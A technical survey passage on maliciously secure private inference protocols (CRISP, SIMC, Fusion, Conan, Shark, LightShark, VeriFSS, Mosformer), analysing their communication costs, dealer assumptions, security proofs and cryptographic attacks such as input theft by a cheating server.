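The online comparison seems to use basic SIMC, not SIMC++. At 8 bytes per ReLU, CRISP's 1.36 MB corresponds to about 170,000 ReLUs. For the same number of ReLUs, SIMC's 2,109 MB is about 12.4 KB each, which is close to the published total for the basic protocol, including the garbled circuit. It is unclear what makes up SIMC's additional 4,063 MB of preprocessing.

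SIMC++, Chandran and colleagues' variant for preprocessing, should take at most about 8 seconds online on this CIFAR-10 network, as MUSE does, although on different machines. CRISP still does its homomorphic encryption online, so a client that has finished preprocessing might get its prediction sooner from SIMC++. Fang and colleagues also don't report testing CRISP against SIMC 2.0, whose largest gains are in the linear layers.

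### Making and storing the keys

The 64 bits per ReLU don't include the keys. By the formula of Boyle and colleagues, the two parties' keys for an exact 32-bit ReLU take up 1.6 KB in total. CRISP needs a second pair for the tags, which brings the total to about 3.3 KB. An ordinary garbled ReLU without tags takes up about as much space, 3 KB by the same paper's formula. The parties can use each key only once.

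For 170,000 ReLUs, the keys would total about 560 MB, half for each party. Fang and colleagues report only 78 MB of preprocessing traffic. CRISP's simpler comparison could make the keys slightly smaller, but not enough to explain the difference, so the measurement may leave out part of the key material.

CRISP also needs a party to generate its keys. The server can prepare the garbled circuits in MUSE and SIMC because it follows the protocol, but it can't generate CRISP's keys. Whoever generates them knows r, and the server sees x + r during the online phase, so it could compute x. Fang and colleagues suggest using a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party, or a two-party protocol with malicious security.

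Like the helper in SPDZ-style protocols, a dealer must not collude with either party, because it knows both r and α. Trusted hardware could play this role. Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues make limited use of it in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* to set up an FSS-based inference protocol between two cloud providers.

The benchmarks appear to assume a dealer, since generating the keys with the generic two-party method that Boyle and colleagues describe would take at least 13 MB per 32-bit comparison, or more than 2 TB for this network. SIMC needs no third party, so CRISP's preprocessing figures aren't directly comparable with SIMC's.

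### The alleged leak in SIMC

Fang and colleagues argue that SIMC can reveal intermediate values when combined with some garbled-circuit optimizations. Optimizations that remove the labels' position bits would instead stop the protocol from working, because the client couldn't tell which ciphertext to decrypt.

The security problem is with reusable garbled circuits, which keep the same labels for many inputs. Over many queries, a client could learn which position bit stands for 0 and which for 1, and then read the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs. It would then know the inputs and outputs of the linear layers between them and could calculate those layers' weights by linear regression. Fang and colleagues tested the regression on a fully connected layer of the CIFAR-10 network and recovered its weights and biases with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

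This experiment shows that a client that knows a layer's inputs and outputs can find the weights, but not that SIMC reveals those inputs and outputs. SIMC's server garbles a new circuit every time. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the security proof covers this basic protocol and that the problem arises only with specific optimisations. Reusing labels would also be unsafe in SIMC, because the labels are one-time keys for the ciphertexts. Xu and colleagues use three common garbling techniques, point-and-permute, free-XOR and half-gates, none of which removes the position bits or reuses labels.

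Free-XOR gives the two labels of every wire the same secret difference, which raises a concern that Fang and colleagues don't discuss. In their description of SIMC, part of each label serves directly as the encryption key. The key to every ciphertext that the client isn't meant to read would then differ from a key it holds by the same secret string, so the client could probably work out α by comparing several of these ciphertexts. An implementation can prevent this by hashing each label before using it as a key.

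### Weak points in CRISP's own check

The guarantee for SIMC's final check depends on arithmetic modulo a prime, but CRISP works modulo a power of two. Fang and colleagues admit that this weakens their proof, because a polynomial can have many more roots modulo a power of two, and they give no upper bound on the client's chance of cheating undetected. As with plain SPDZ-style tags, an error in the top bit can go undetected half the time.

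CRISP proposes adding SPDZ2k's extra bits, but its tests used 32-bit numbers, apparently without those bits. A statistical security of ρ = 40 would require 78-bit numbers, which would raise the online traffic per ReLU from 64 to 156 bits and make the keys about 3.5 times as large.

CKKS causes another problem because its results are approximate, while the check requires a sum to be exactly zero. If a linear layer's value is off by 1 after decryption, the input tag that the ReLU protocol computes from it is off by α, and an honest client fails the check. The server can't accept sums close to zero instead, because the check multiplies each error by a random coefficient.

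The protocol would work if the parties could always round to the correct integer, but the product of two 32-bit numbers can have 64 bits, and CKKS would have to preserve all of them exactly. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they ensure this. They name CKKS errors as one likely reason accuracy fell slightly, from 99.31% to 99.23% on MNIST and from 81.61% to 81.56% on CIFAR-10.

The protocol description also seems to leave a gap unrelated to rounding. For every linear layer after the first, the client sends three ciphertexts, containing the values, the tags, and the complex numbers that combine them. The server checks the first two against each other but multiplies its matrix by the third. The client proves that it knows what each ciphertext contains, but not that the third matches the first two.

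In the hidden layers, the next ReLU's input tag would expose a false value in the third ciphertext. No ReLU follows the last layer, so the final check does not cover its third ciphertext. A client could run the same input twice, adding 1 to one of the last layer's inputs the second time. If the weight on that input is 5, the output rises by 5. In a network with ten outputs, the client would learn ten weights this way. According to the security proof, any deviation almost certainly causes an abort, but the proof's final equation has no term for this deviation.

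The client could also change only a tag in the third ciphertext at a hidden layer. The protocol would then abort unless the weights on that input were all zero, which is the kind of selective failure that SIMC's second test prevents.

Both problems should be easy to fix. In CKKS, the server can multiply a ciphertext by j, so it can build the third ciphertext from the first two, and the client doesn't need to send it.

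## Fusion and Conan: protection against a malicious server

MUSE, SIMC and CRISP protect the server's weights from a cheating client but do not protect the client from a cheating server. Fusion, by Dong and colleagues, and Conan (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) protect the client instead. Both assume that the client follows the protocol and that the server may deviate from it in any way.

### What the client needs

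A malicious server can return wrong answers, which could mislead a patient or a doctor. It can also run a cheaper model than the one it sells, or send messages crafted to reveal the client's input.

Substituting a cheaper model saves money, so even a company with no interest in its customers' data has a reason to do it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for a language model with 405 billion parameters but serves one with 70 billion. A provider can also substitute the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which looks for substitution in the text a service returns, treats a low rate of substitution as the hard and economically relevant case, because most responses are still genuine.

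The client therefore needs correct computation, a model with the promised accuracy, and privacy for its input. Full malicious security provides correct computation and privacy but doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy, because the server can enter any weights, including different ones for each query. MUSE relies on the server's reputation for all three guarantees.

### Fusion: test samples and repeated copies

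Fusion's client catches a cheating server by including questions whose answers it already knows. The method, which Dong and colleagues call mix-and-check, works on a batch of queries:

1. The client makes B copies of each of its R queries. It adds T public samples with known labels, such as X-rays from a published collection, and shuffles everything.
2. The parties run an ordinary semi-honest protocol on each of the RB + T samples, and the client gets the results.
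3. The client measures the model's accuracy on the public samples and aborts if it is below an agreed threshold.
4. The client compares the B results for each query and aborts if any of them differ.

The idea comes from cut-and-choose, with the public samples replacing the opened circuits. The server doesn't have to open anything that would reveal its weights, because the client only compares the result for each sample with a label it already has.

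To get a wrong answer accepted for one query, the server has to give the same wrong answer in exactly the B runs that hold copies of that query. It isn't supposed to see what a sample contains, so it has to guess which runs those are. With two queries, two copies of each, and two public samples, the server can choose 15 different pairs among the six runs. Only two of those pairs are copies of the same query, so a random guess succeeds with probability 2/15.

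In general, a server that falsifies i queries succeeds with probability

C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Dong and colleagues prove that if T is at least B, this is never more than R / C(RB + T, B), the value for a single query. The client searches for the B and T that need the fewest runs while keeping this bound below 2^−ρ.

### The cost of one setting

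For their main comparison, Dong and colleagues used 1,845 speech samples and a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each. With ρ = 40 and at least 100 public samples, the search gives B = 5 and T = 100. The parties run the network 1,845·5 + 100 = 9,325 times, or about 5.05 times per query. The bound on cheating is 1,845 / C(9,325, 5), or about 2^−48, whereas four copies would give only 2^−36.

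The protocol underneath was Cheetah, the semi-honest system from 2022. The malicious baseline was LevioSA, a general two-party protocol from 2019 that protects against either party:

| 1,845 queries | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LevioSA | 34.6 min | 20.7 GiB |
| Fusion over Cheetah | 0.72 min | 0.67 GiB |

Fusion was 48 times faster and used 31 times less communication. Much of this advantage comes from Cheetah, since Fusion itself only multiplies the number of runs. Fusion takes about five times as much time and communication as plain Cheetah.

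The overhead depends strongly on batch size. Dong and colleagues also ran ResNet-50 with 100 public samples per batch. The figures in this table are per query, and those for plain Cheetah are Fusion's figures divided by the number of runs.

| Protocol | Queries | Copies | Runs per query | Traffic | Local | Long-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 39.9 GiB | 20.4 min | 34.2 min |
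| Fusion | 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 19.7 GiB | 10.1 min | 16.9 min |
| Fusion | 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 13.2 GiB | 6.8 min | 11.3 min |
| Fusion | 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 10.1 GiB | 5.2 min | 8.7 min |
| CrypTFlow2 | – | – | 1 | 26.7 GiB | 4.0 min | 10.2 min |
| Cheetah | – | – | 1 | 1.9 GiB | 1.0 min | 1.7 min |

The abstract reports that Fusion is 1.18 times faster than CrypTFlow2 over the long-distance network. On the local network, Fusion is 1.30 times slower, as Dong and colleagues state in their slides, although the paper's introduction calls it faster there too. CrypTFlow2 is an older protocol than the one inside Fusion, so the comparison does not show the fivefold overhead.

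The overhead per query is much higher for a client with few queries. With 100 public samples, a single query needs nine copies, so the parties run the neural network 109 times. On ResNet-50, that would take about three hours over the long-distance network. A client with 512 queries would wait about three days for the batch to finish, and it can't complete the checks until then.

### How much the accuracy test catches

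The bound of 2^−40 covers a server that uses a good model on the public samples and falsifies some of the queries. A server that uses the same mediocre model throughout gives consistent answers to every copy, so only the accuracy test can catch it, and a test on 100 samples is imprecise. If the threshold is 95%, a model that is right 90% of the time passes in about 6% of cases, and one that is right 93% of the time passes in nearly 30%. An honest server whose model is exactly 95% accurate fails in 38% of cases, so the client would have to set the threshold below the promised accuracy.

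A server that substitutes the model in only some runs is easier to catch. If it uses a model that needs less computation in a random 1% of the runs, some copies of the same query will probably return different results.

The threshold also weakens the bound on small batches. The calculation assumes that the server must answer every public sample correctly, but the client aborts only when accuracy falls below the threshold. If the client accepts four wrong answers in 100, the server can falsify 12 runs in the batch of eight queries, and it succeeds if they consist of all eight copies of one query and four public samples. This raises its chance of success from about 2^−40 to 2^−34. With 128 or more queries, falsifying extra runs doesn't help.

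### Stealing the input while returning correct answers

More seriously, Chen and colleagues found that output checks can't detect a server that reads the client's data and then returns the right answer. They describe one attack on protocols that use garbled circuits and another on protocols that use oblivious transfer (OT) for the ReLU.

In a DELPHI-style protocol, the server can remove the client's mask r₂ without changing the garbled circuit, so inspecting the circuit wouldn't expose the attack. In the OT for r₂, the server offers the label for 0 as both options for every bit. The circuit then adds 0 whatever the mask is, and the server decodes the intermediate value in the clear.

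The server still has to deliver a correct prediction, although the client's later shares assume the mask r₂. For this it replaces the last matrix with zeros during preprocessing. Take the first example of the DELPHI-style protocol, where the ReLU returns 6 and r₂ is 8, and add a last layer with weight 5, so that the correct prediction is 30:

| | Honest server | Cheating server |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing: the client receives | 5·8 + 9 = 49 | 0·8 + 9 = 9 |
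| After the ReLU: the server decodes | 6 + 8 = 14 | 6 |
| The server sends | 5·14 + 9 = 79 | 5·6 + 9 = 39 |
| The client subtracts its share and reads | 79 − 49 = 30 | 39 − 9 = 30 |

A server that steals the whole image, as described earlier, can run the real model on it and return the result through the last layer.

In CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah, which don't use garbled circuits, the server is the receiver in an OT at one step of the ReLU. In the semi-honest OT that Chen and colleagues use as an example, the receiver sends two public keys and is supposed to know the secret key for only one of them. A malicious receiver generates both key pairs, so it can decrypt both messages and learn the client's inputs to the step while the protocol continues normally. An OT secure against malicious receivers would stop this attack, but it wouldn't help ABY or DELPHI, where the server garbles the circuits.

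Dong and colleagues ran Fusion on top of these four protocols, ABY, DELPHI, CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah. Fusion therefore doesn't keep the client's input private from a malicious server in any of the versions they tested. MUSE and SIMC should have the same weakness, since their servers also garble the circuits, but their papers don't claim that they protect the client. LevioSA, Overdrive and authenticated garbling aren't affected, because they are designed to stay secure when either party is malicious.

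Fusion's security proof doesn't account for the attack because it treats the semi-honest protocol as a trusted party. Dong and colleagues argue that the server sees only random shares, which a simulator can reproduce. But semi-honest security guarantees this only for a server that follows the protocol. Dong and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the criticism.

The theft also undermines the guarantee of correct answers. The bound on cheating assumes the server can't tell the samples apart. Once it can see the images, it can recognise the copies of a query, and it may identify the public samples by matching them to the collection they came from. It can then give the same wrong answer to every copy of one query and pass both checks.

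Running Fusion over a protocol that keeps the input private from a malicious server would stop these attacks but still allow a selective failure attack. In a single run, the server could use weights that give a wrong label only for images with a certain feature, such as a tumour. If that run contains a query with the feature, the labels for that query's copies disagree and the client aborts. The server then learns that one of the client's images had the feature.

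The remaining protection covers only a server that swaps its model but otherwise follows the protocol. A provider that just wants to save money may behave this way, but this guarantee is much weaker than malicious security.

### Conan: commit first, then prove

Conan checks the server's calculations during the protocol instead of relying on the final answers. In the first of its two phases, the server commits to its weights and proves in zero knowledge that they reach the promised accuracy on a test set. In the second, which runs for every query, tags force the server to use those weights.

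The commitment is a kind of MAC. The client picks a secret key α. For each weight w, the client holds a random number K and the server holds M = K + αw, so M and −K are additive shares of the tag αw. As with SPDZ's tags, the server can't later claim a different weight without guessing α.

Zero-knowledge proofs work well when one party knows all the secrets, but in two-party inference the parties share every intermediate value. Conan gets around this by splitting each product. Let the layer's input be x = x_C + x_S, where the client holds x_C and the server holds x_S. Then

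Wx = Wx_C + Wx_S.

The server knows both factors of Wx_S, so it multiplies them itself and proves that the result is correct. The parties compute shares of Wx_C with homomorphic encryption, and the client checks the server's part through its tags. This avoids the slow approach discussed under generic compilers, which requires a general proof about homomorphic operations. *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service* (2024) does use such a general proof, in succinct form.

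The proof of a product uses the same tags. Suppose the server claims that wx = z, where all three numbers have tags. Writing K_w, K_x and K_z for the client's numbers and M_w, M_x and M_z for the server's, the definitions give

K_w·K_x + αK_z = M_w·M_x − α(w·M_x + x·M_w − M_z) + α²(wx − z).

The client can compute the left side. If the claim is true, the last term is zero, and the server can supply the product M_w·M_x and the bracket that follows it, both hidden by a random mask. If the claim is false, the server would have to compensate for a multiple of α², which it can't do without guessing α.

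Proving every multiplication in a matrix product separately would take too long, so the client picks a random vector a, and the server proves that (aᵀW)x_S equals aᵀ times its claimed result. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, this reduces the number of multiplications the server must prove from a million to a thousand.

For the ReLU, Conan reverses DELPHI's roles, so the client garbles the circuit and the server evaluates it. The server receives its input labels through an OT secure against a malicious receiver. It no longer chooses the circuit or the labels, so it can't remove a mask. As in SIMC, the labels on the output wires serve as keys for new tags, but Conan sends one number per bit instead of two. The circuit also needs no gates for the comparison, because negative numbers are stored just below the prime modulus and the top bit gives the sign as long as the values are small enough.

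The same design leaves the server exposed to a malicious client. A client that garbles the circuits can read the server's intermediate values, as DELPHI's server can read the client's, and could calculate the weights from them.

### What Conan costs

Chen and colleagues tested Conan with a 44-bit prime and ρ = 40 on two small convolutional networks, a two-layer one for MNIST and a seven-layer one for CIFAR-10. Each entry gives the traffic, then the times on a local network (584 MB/s) and a long-distance network (44 MB/s).

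| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and accuracy proof | 102 MB, 59 / 62 s | 129 MB, 71 / 74 s |
| One query, no preprocessing | 123 MB, 7.5 / 11.4 s | 1,510 MB, 44 / 76 s |
| One query with preprocessing: before the input is known | 191 MB, 6.4 / 8.9 s | 2,790 MB, 46 / 90 s |
| One query with preprocessing: online | 10 MB, 0.8 / 3.5 s | 236 MB, 7.9 / 25 s |

Preprocessing shortens the wait but doubles the total traffic on CIFAR-10.

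Each client needs its own commitment and accuracy proof, which Chen and colleagues describe as one-time, because the tags use the client's own key. The protocol doesn't ensure that different clients get the same model. The figures for this phase seem to cover a test set of a single image. A test on 100 images could take up to two hours for the CIFAR-10 network on one processor thread.

On MNIST, Conan was 17 times faster than Overdrive, the maliciously secure baseline, and used 72 times less traffic. On CIFAR-10, it was 67 times faster and used 164 times less traffic. Chen and colleagues took Overdrive's results from the MUSE paper, where it ran on eight threads, while Conan used one, so the comparison understates Conan's advantage in computation. But Overdrive is an easy baseline to beat, as it was for MUSE.

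The evaluation doesn't include a comparison with a semi-honest system, but its traffic figures allow a rough one. The CIFAR-10 network has about 173,000 ReLUs, and its non-linear layers took 1,402 MB, or about 8 KB per ReLU. That is less than SIMC's 12 KB and about ten times the 0.8 KB of the semi-honest CrypTFlow2.

Chen and colleagues expect Conan to work for transformers too, but they haven't tested it on one. Operations such as exponentiation and division take 3,000 to 11,000 gates each in a Boolean circuit, compared with a few hundred for a ReLU.

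### Test data that the server has seen

A proof of accuracy on one test set is weak evidence of accuracy on other data if the server knew the test set when it trained the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a dishonest provider can forge its training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit but performs poorly on other data. The provider could prove that one such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data, but the model scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The cryptography works as intended, since the accuracy on the audit data is real. Six of the nine recent certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable.

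Their remedy is test data that is independent of the model and its training data. Conan makes this possible because the server commits to its model before it proves anything. The client would have to collect its own samples and reveal them only after the commitment. If the server later commits to a new model, the client needs new samples, because the server has seen the old ones.

A commitment doesn't prove the model's effective size either. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a large declared architecture can be filled with weights that compute only what a small model would, while the proofs of inference remain valid. Accuracy on fresh data is a better test for a client that cares about the quality of the answers.

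Fusion hides the test samples from an honest server, but it takes them from public datasets that the server may have trained on. The server also never commits to a model, so it can change the weights between batches.

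## Shark and LightShark: protection against either party

Shark (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, *SHARK*, 2025) protects whichever party is honest, while the inference protocols from MUSE to Conan each protect only one party. Shark combines the masked comparisons of function secret sharing (FSS) with SPDZ-style tags. It relies on a dealer to supply correct keys and random numbers before the client has an input.

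### A ReLU when either party may cheat

CRISP's server holds the tag key α, which is safe only because that server follows the protocol. A protocol that protects both parties gives each only a share of α, as SPDZ does.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, describe the general form of such protocols. The parties hold authenticated shares of every value that passes from one operation to the next. The details vary between systems, but a ReLU can work as follows:

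1. In preprocessing, the dealer picks a mask r and gives the parties authenticated shares of it, along with comparison keys for that mask.
2. Online, the parties add their shares of x and r and open c = x + r.
3. Each party evaluates its keys at c. As in CRISP, one key gives a share of ReLU(x) and the other a share of its tag.
4. The parties multiply the result by the next layer's secret weights, using authenticated matrix triples from the dealer.

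A party can cheat by opening a false share, evaluating its key on the wrong number or ignoring the key. Each of these only shifts a value and its tag, so, as in SPDZ, the tag check detects the cheating unless the party guesses α.

Here too, the parties must finish these checks before they open the prediction. Xue, Li and colleagues point out that an unchecked error leaks information even if the cheater never sees x. For example, adding 10 changes the result of the comparison if x is −6 but not if x is −60, so any visible change in the output reveals something about x. The prediction also has a tag, so the client can detect a false share from the server.

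### Truncation

After a multiplication, a semi-honest party can drop the extra fractional bits from its own share and accept a small error. This doesn't work with tags, because dropping bits from a share of αx doesn't give a share of α times the shortened x.

The dealer can solve this problem because it knows the mask r. It hands out authenticated shares of the shortened mask as well as of r itself. The parties open c = x + r, shorten c, which is now public, and subtract the shortened mask. The result is too large by 1 if the dropped bits of c are smaller than those of r, so the parties use another comparison key to check for this and correct it.

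To drop two bits from x = 22, the parties divide by 4 and round down, which should give 5. With r = 103, they open c = x + r = 125. Dropping two bits from each gives 31 for c and 25 for r, a difference of 6. The remainder for c is 1, which is less than the remainder of 3 for r, so they subtract 1 and get 5. Every secret term in this calculation has a tag, so the parties can compute the new tag the same way. With α = 37, it is 37·31 − 37·25 − 37·1 = 185, which is 37·5. If x + r can wrap around the modulus, they need one more comparison to correct for it.

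### How much the dealer has to send

The dealer must prepare new keys for every ReLU, truncation and other non-linear operation in every query. Xue, Li and colleagues cite 17.1 GB of material from the dealer for one 128-token query to BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, under semi-honest FSS. Llama 2 7B takes 256 GB. FSS keys make up more than 90% of this material.

Xue, Li and colleagues modelled a maliciously secure protocol similar to Shark as the baseline for a competing design. Their figures are estimates, not measurements of Shark itself. They estimated that one BERT-base query requires 37.6 GB of data, 2.2 times the semi-honest figure. Sending that much over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about 50 minutes. On a local network, the query would take 43.9 seconds, including 37.6 seconds to distribute the dealer's material, compared with 18.8 seconds for the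 semi-honest version.

A service can distribute the keys overnight and answer queries quickly the next day, but it has to store the keys until then and can answer only as many queries as it has keys for.

### LightShark's smaller comparison key

*LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of the comparison keys. It starts from Grotto, a 2023 semi-honest system whose keys are half the usual size. Gupta and colleagues had written that nobody knew how to make Grotto secure against malicious parties.

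An ordinary comparison key has two corrections for each input bit, one for the random seed and one for the output value. Grotto instead uses a key for a point function, which is 1 at a single position r and 0 everywhere else. This key leaves out most of the output corrections. If r is 5 and the positions run from 0 to 7, the function's table is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. To compare c with r, the parties add the entries from 0 to c. The sum is 1 if c is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. The key describes the table as a binary tree, so the parties can add whole branches at once without visiting every entry.

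LightShark builds its keys on a "correlated" tree, in which each parent node's random string is the XOR of its two children's strings. The two parties' strings differ by a fixed secret Δ at nodes on the path to r and are equal at all other nodes. The strings are therefore shares of Δ times a bit that is 1 if the branch contains r and 0 otherwise. Authenticated garbling uses tags of the same form. The parties could combine the strings of a few branches to get a tag on the comparison's result without a second key, which is probably why Zeng and colleagues chose this tree.

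LightShark implements ReLU, truncation and splines (functions made of several polynomial pieces), and runs VGG-16, BERT and GPT models. It was 1.49 to 2.69 times faster than Shark and used 66.7% less communication on BERT-base. It is unclear from the abstract which phases these figures cover. Halving the comparison keys can't by itself reduce traffic by two thirds, so other savings must contribute.

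The choice of phases matters because the dealer's traffic can be far larger than traffic between the parties. In Shark's published code, kanav99's *Shark*, key generation is a separate step that the user runs on both machines before starting the two parties. A benchmark that times only the parties would leave out the dealer's work and the transfer of the keys. If LightShark's 66.7% reduction applied to the dealer's material, the estimated 37.6 GB for BERT-base would shrink to about 12.5 GB, which is still a lot for one query.

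### What the dealer could do

Shark's dealer, like CRISP's, knows α and every mask, so it must not collude with either party. In Shark, collusion with the client would also expose the weights, because the client sees L − A for every weight matrix L and could recover L if the dealer revealed A.

A dealer that makes mistakes is dangerous too, because a tag shows only that nobody changed a number after the dealer issued it. In the earlier SPDZ example, the parties multiplied −3 by 2 with the triple A = 10, B = 4 and AB = 40. If the dealer issues 41 for AB with a valid tag, the product becomes −5 instead of −6, and every check still succeeds.

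Xue, Li and colleagues propose implementing the dealer in hardware. Their design, VIGOR-DFA, places a small protected module next to each party's graphics processor. The two modules share a secret from which they derive the same random choices, so each can generate its own party's keys when needed. In their model, this cuts the material sent in advance for BERT-base from 37.6 GB to under 1 MB, and the query takes 3.8 seconds on a local network. The earlier semi-honest version of the hardware takes 1.4 seconds.

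The parties then have to trust the modules completely. A module that holds r and receives x + r can compute x, so FSS keeps nothing secret from it, as Xue, Li and colleagues acknowledge. In their performance model, letting the module compute the ReLU directly would be marginally faster. Their proof covers one malicious host but excludes physical attacks on the modules, and their timings come from the performance model, not a manufactured chip.

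### Making keys without a dealer

*Distributed Function Secret Sharing And Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the attempts to remove the dealer. The main difficulty is that the parties have to build keys around a mask that neither is allowed to know.

In a point-function key, each level of the tree corresponds to one bit of r. Each party expands its random string at a node into two, one for the left branch and one for the right. On the branch that leads away from r, the correction must make the two parties' strings equal so that their outputs cancel. The correction is therefore the XOR of both parties' strings on that branch. A dealer knows r and both parties' strings, so it can calculate the correction directly. Two parties who don't trust each other have to calculate it without showing each other their strings or learning which branch leads to r. They need the correction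 for one level before they can start on the next, so the number of rounds grows with the number of bits in r.

For small tables, each party can expand the whole tree and, at each level, XOR all its left strings into one total and all its right strings into another. Away from the path to r, both parties have the same strings, so these cancel when the parties combine their totals. Only the values for the two branches under the node on the path remain, and the parties use oblivious transfer to select the correct one without revealing the bit of r. But a 32-bit table has more than four billion entries, which is too many to expand for every ReLU. The parties can instead expand only the path inside a general secure computation, but this takes at least the 13 MB per 32-bit comparison mentioned for CRISP.

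A malicious party can also submit false totals. It might produce a key that is wrong at only one position, so the error appears only if c equals that position. Testing the finished key isn't enough, because the party could use a different one in the online phase.

### VeriFSS

*Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with VeriFSS. The parties jointly generate a key that outputs both the function's value and that value multiplied by a secret number. The second output serves as a tag, so a party can't substitute a false output during the online phase.

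Before using a key, the parties certify that its table has only one non-zero entry. They compute three sums over the table, which Xue, Liu and colleagues call moments. One way to do this is to assign a random weight w to each position and compute

S₀ = Σv, S₁ = Σwv and S₂ = Σw²v,

where v is the table's entry. If only one entry is non-zero, S₀S₂ = S₁². If there are two, u at weight w₁ and v at weight w₂, then

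S₀S₂ − S₁² = uv(w₁ − w₂)²,

which is zero only if the two weights are equal. Each party can add up its own shares of the table, and the tags prevent it from reporting a false sum. In binary fields, an odd number of equal entries can also pass this test, so VeriFSS has a further equation that checks the position.

For a table with 2^16 entries, VeriFSS took 5.7 milliseconds to generate a key and 3.3 to certify it. Certified keys were 5.4% larger than those of a semi-honest protocol without a dealer. When the parties certified many keys together, certification traffic approached 1,282 bytes per key. Over a connection with a 50-millisecond round trip, a session took 1.15 seconds whether it certified one key or 64.

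The following rough estimates assume a network with 100,000 ReLUs and one such key per ReLU. Generating and certifying the keys one after another, at 9 milliseconds each, would take 15 minutes. Certification would send about 128 MB. Generation would send five field elements per party per level, which adds about 256 MB at 16 bytes per element. The total is under 400 MB, compared with 640 MB for a set of semi-honest garbled circuits.

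This estimate is probably too low for a real network, because each ReLU needs a comparison key, truncation needs more keys, and linear layers need triples. The length of the numbers matters even more. If the parties have to add up the whole table, as the three sums suggest, a 32-bit key would take 65,536 times as long as a 16-bit key, or about ten minutes per ReLU. VeriFSS therefore looks practical for networks that can do comparisons on numbers of about 16 bits, but not as a direct replacement for Shark's dealer at 32 or 64 bits.

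VeriFSS also allows a small leak. Xue, Liu and colleagues injected 1,400 errors of seven kinds into key generation. The protocol rejected every error of six kinds but only 105 of the 200 errors of the seventh kind, exactly those in which the attacked bit of the hidden position was 1. If the protocol does not reject such an error, the cheater learns that the bit is 0. In a ReLU, the hidden position is the mask r. A cheater who attacks the lowest bit of r without being detected learns that r is even, and can then tell from x + r whether x is even or odd.

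If the protocol aborts, the cheater has learned one bit of a mask that the parties will never use. Each further bit the cheater attacks halves its chance of avoiding an abort, so an attack on ten bits succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. This selective failure is much less harmful than one that tests the client's input directly. Xue, Liu and colleagues include it in their security definition and say that the best comparable protocols leak just as much.

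### Mosformer: three servers instead of two parties

A third party makes checking the keys much easier. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a system for transformers, assumes three servers, at most one of which is malicious. The client and the model's owner split their data among the servers and don't have to take part in the computation.

The servers take turns as dealer, each generating keys for the other two. If the dealer is malicious, both recipients are honest and can check the keys together. If a recipient is malicious, the dealer is honest, so the keys are correct. The recipients check that the table has at most one non-zero entry, that its entries add up to 1, and that the 1 is in the agreed position. The dealer knows the mask, but the recipients never show it the masked number.

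Mosformer also avoids large tables. To compare two numbers, the servers work from the highest bit down. At each position, they compute the first number's bit minus the second's, plus 1, plus the number of higher positions where the bits differ. Comparing 3 (0011) with 5 (0101) gives 1, 0, 3, 3, and comparing 7 (0111) with 5 gives 1, 1, 2, 2. A zero appears exactly when the first number is smaller, so the servers only need to test these small values for zero. For 32-bit numbers, each test uses a 64-entry table, which the servers expand in advance and look up online. By the published formula, the keys for one comparison take about 5 KB per recipient.

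A server can still cheat online after the keys have been checked, so all three pairs of servers perform the comparison, each with different keys. At least one pair is honest, and a tag check on the combined result exposes any error. Cheng and colleagues report that a 32-bit comparison takes 18 rounds and 760 bits, although the formula in their comparison table gives 822 bits. Falcon, an earlier three-party system with malicious security, needs 29 rounds and about 3.9 times as much communication.

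Transformers also need operations such as division and reciprocal square roots. A lookup table for the inverse of a 32-bit number would have four billion entries. Mosformer first scales the number into a narrow range, which reduces the table to fewer than 4,096 entries at 12 bits of precision. The servers also switch to 16- or 32-bit numbers for the non-linear layers, and this change cut running time by 30% and communication by 25%.

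On a basic transformer block, Mosformer was 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Falcon and Privformer, another maliciously secure three-party system. On BERT and GPT-2, its online phase was 1.2 to 9 times faster than those of several semi-honest systems, including the two-party systems BOLT and BumbleBee. These comparisons leave out the setup phase, in which Mosformer's servers generate, check and expand their keys.

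Much of Mosformer's advantage comes from assuming that no two of its three servers collude. Each server holds two of the three shares of every value, so any two could together reconstruct the client's input and the model. In a two-party protocol, the client is one of the parties and can protect its own input, but with Mosformer it has to trust that three operators, probably chosen by the service, will stay independent.
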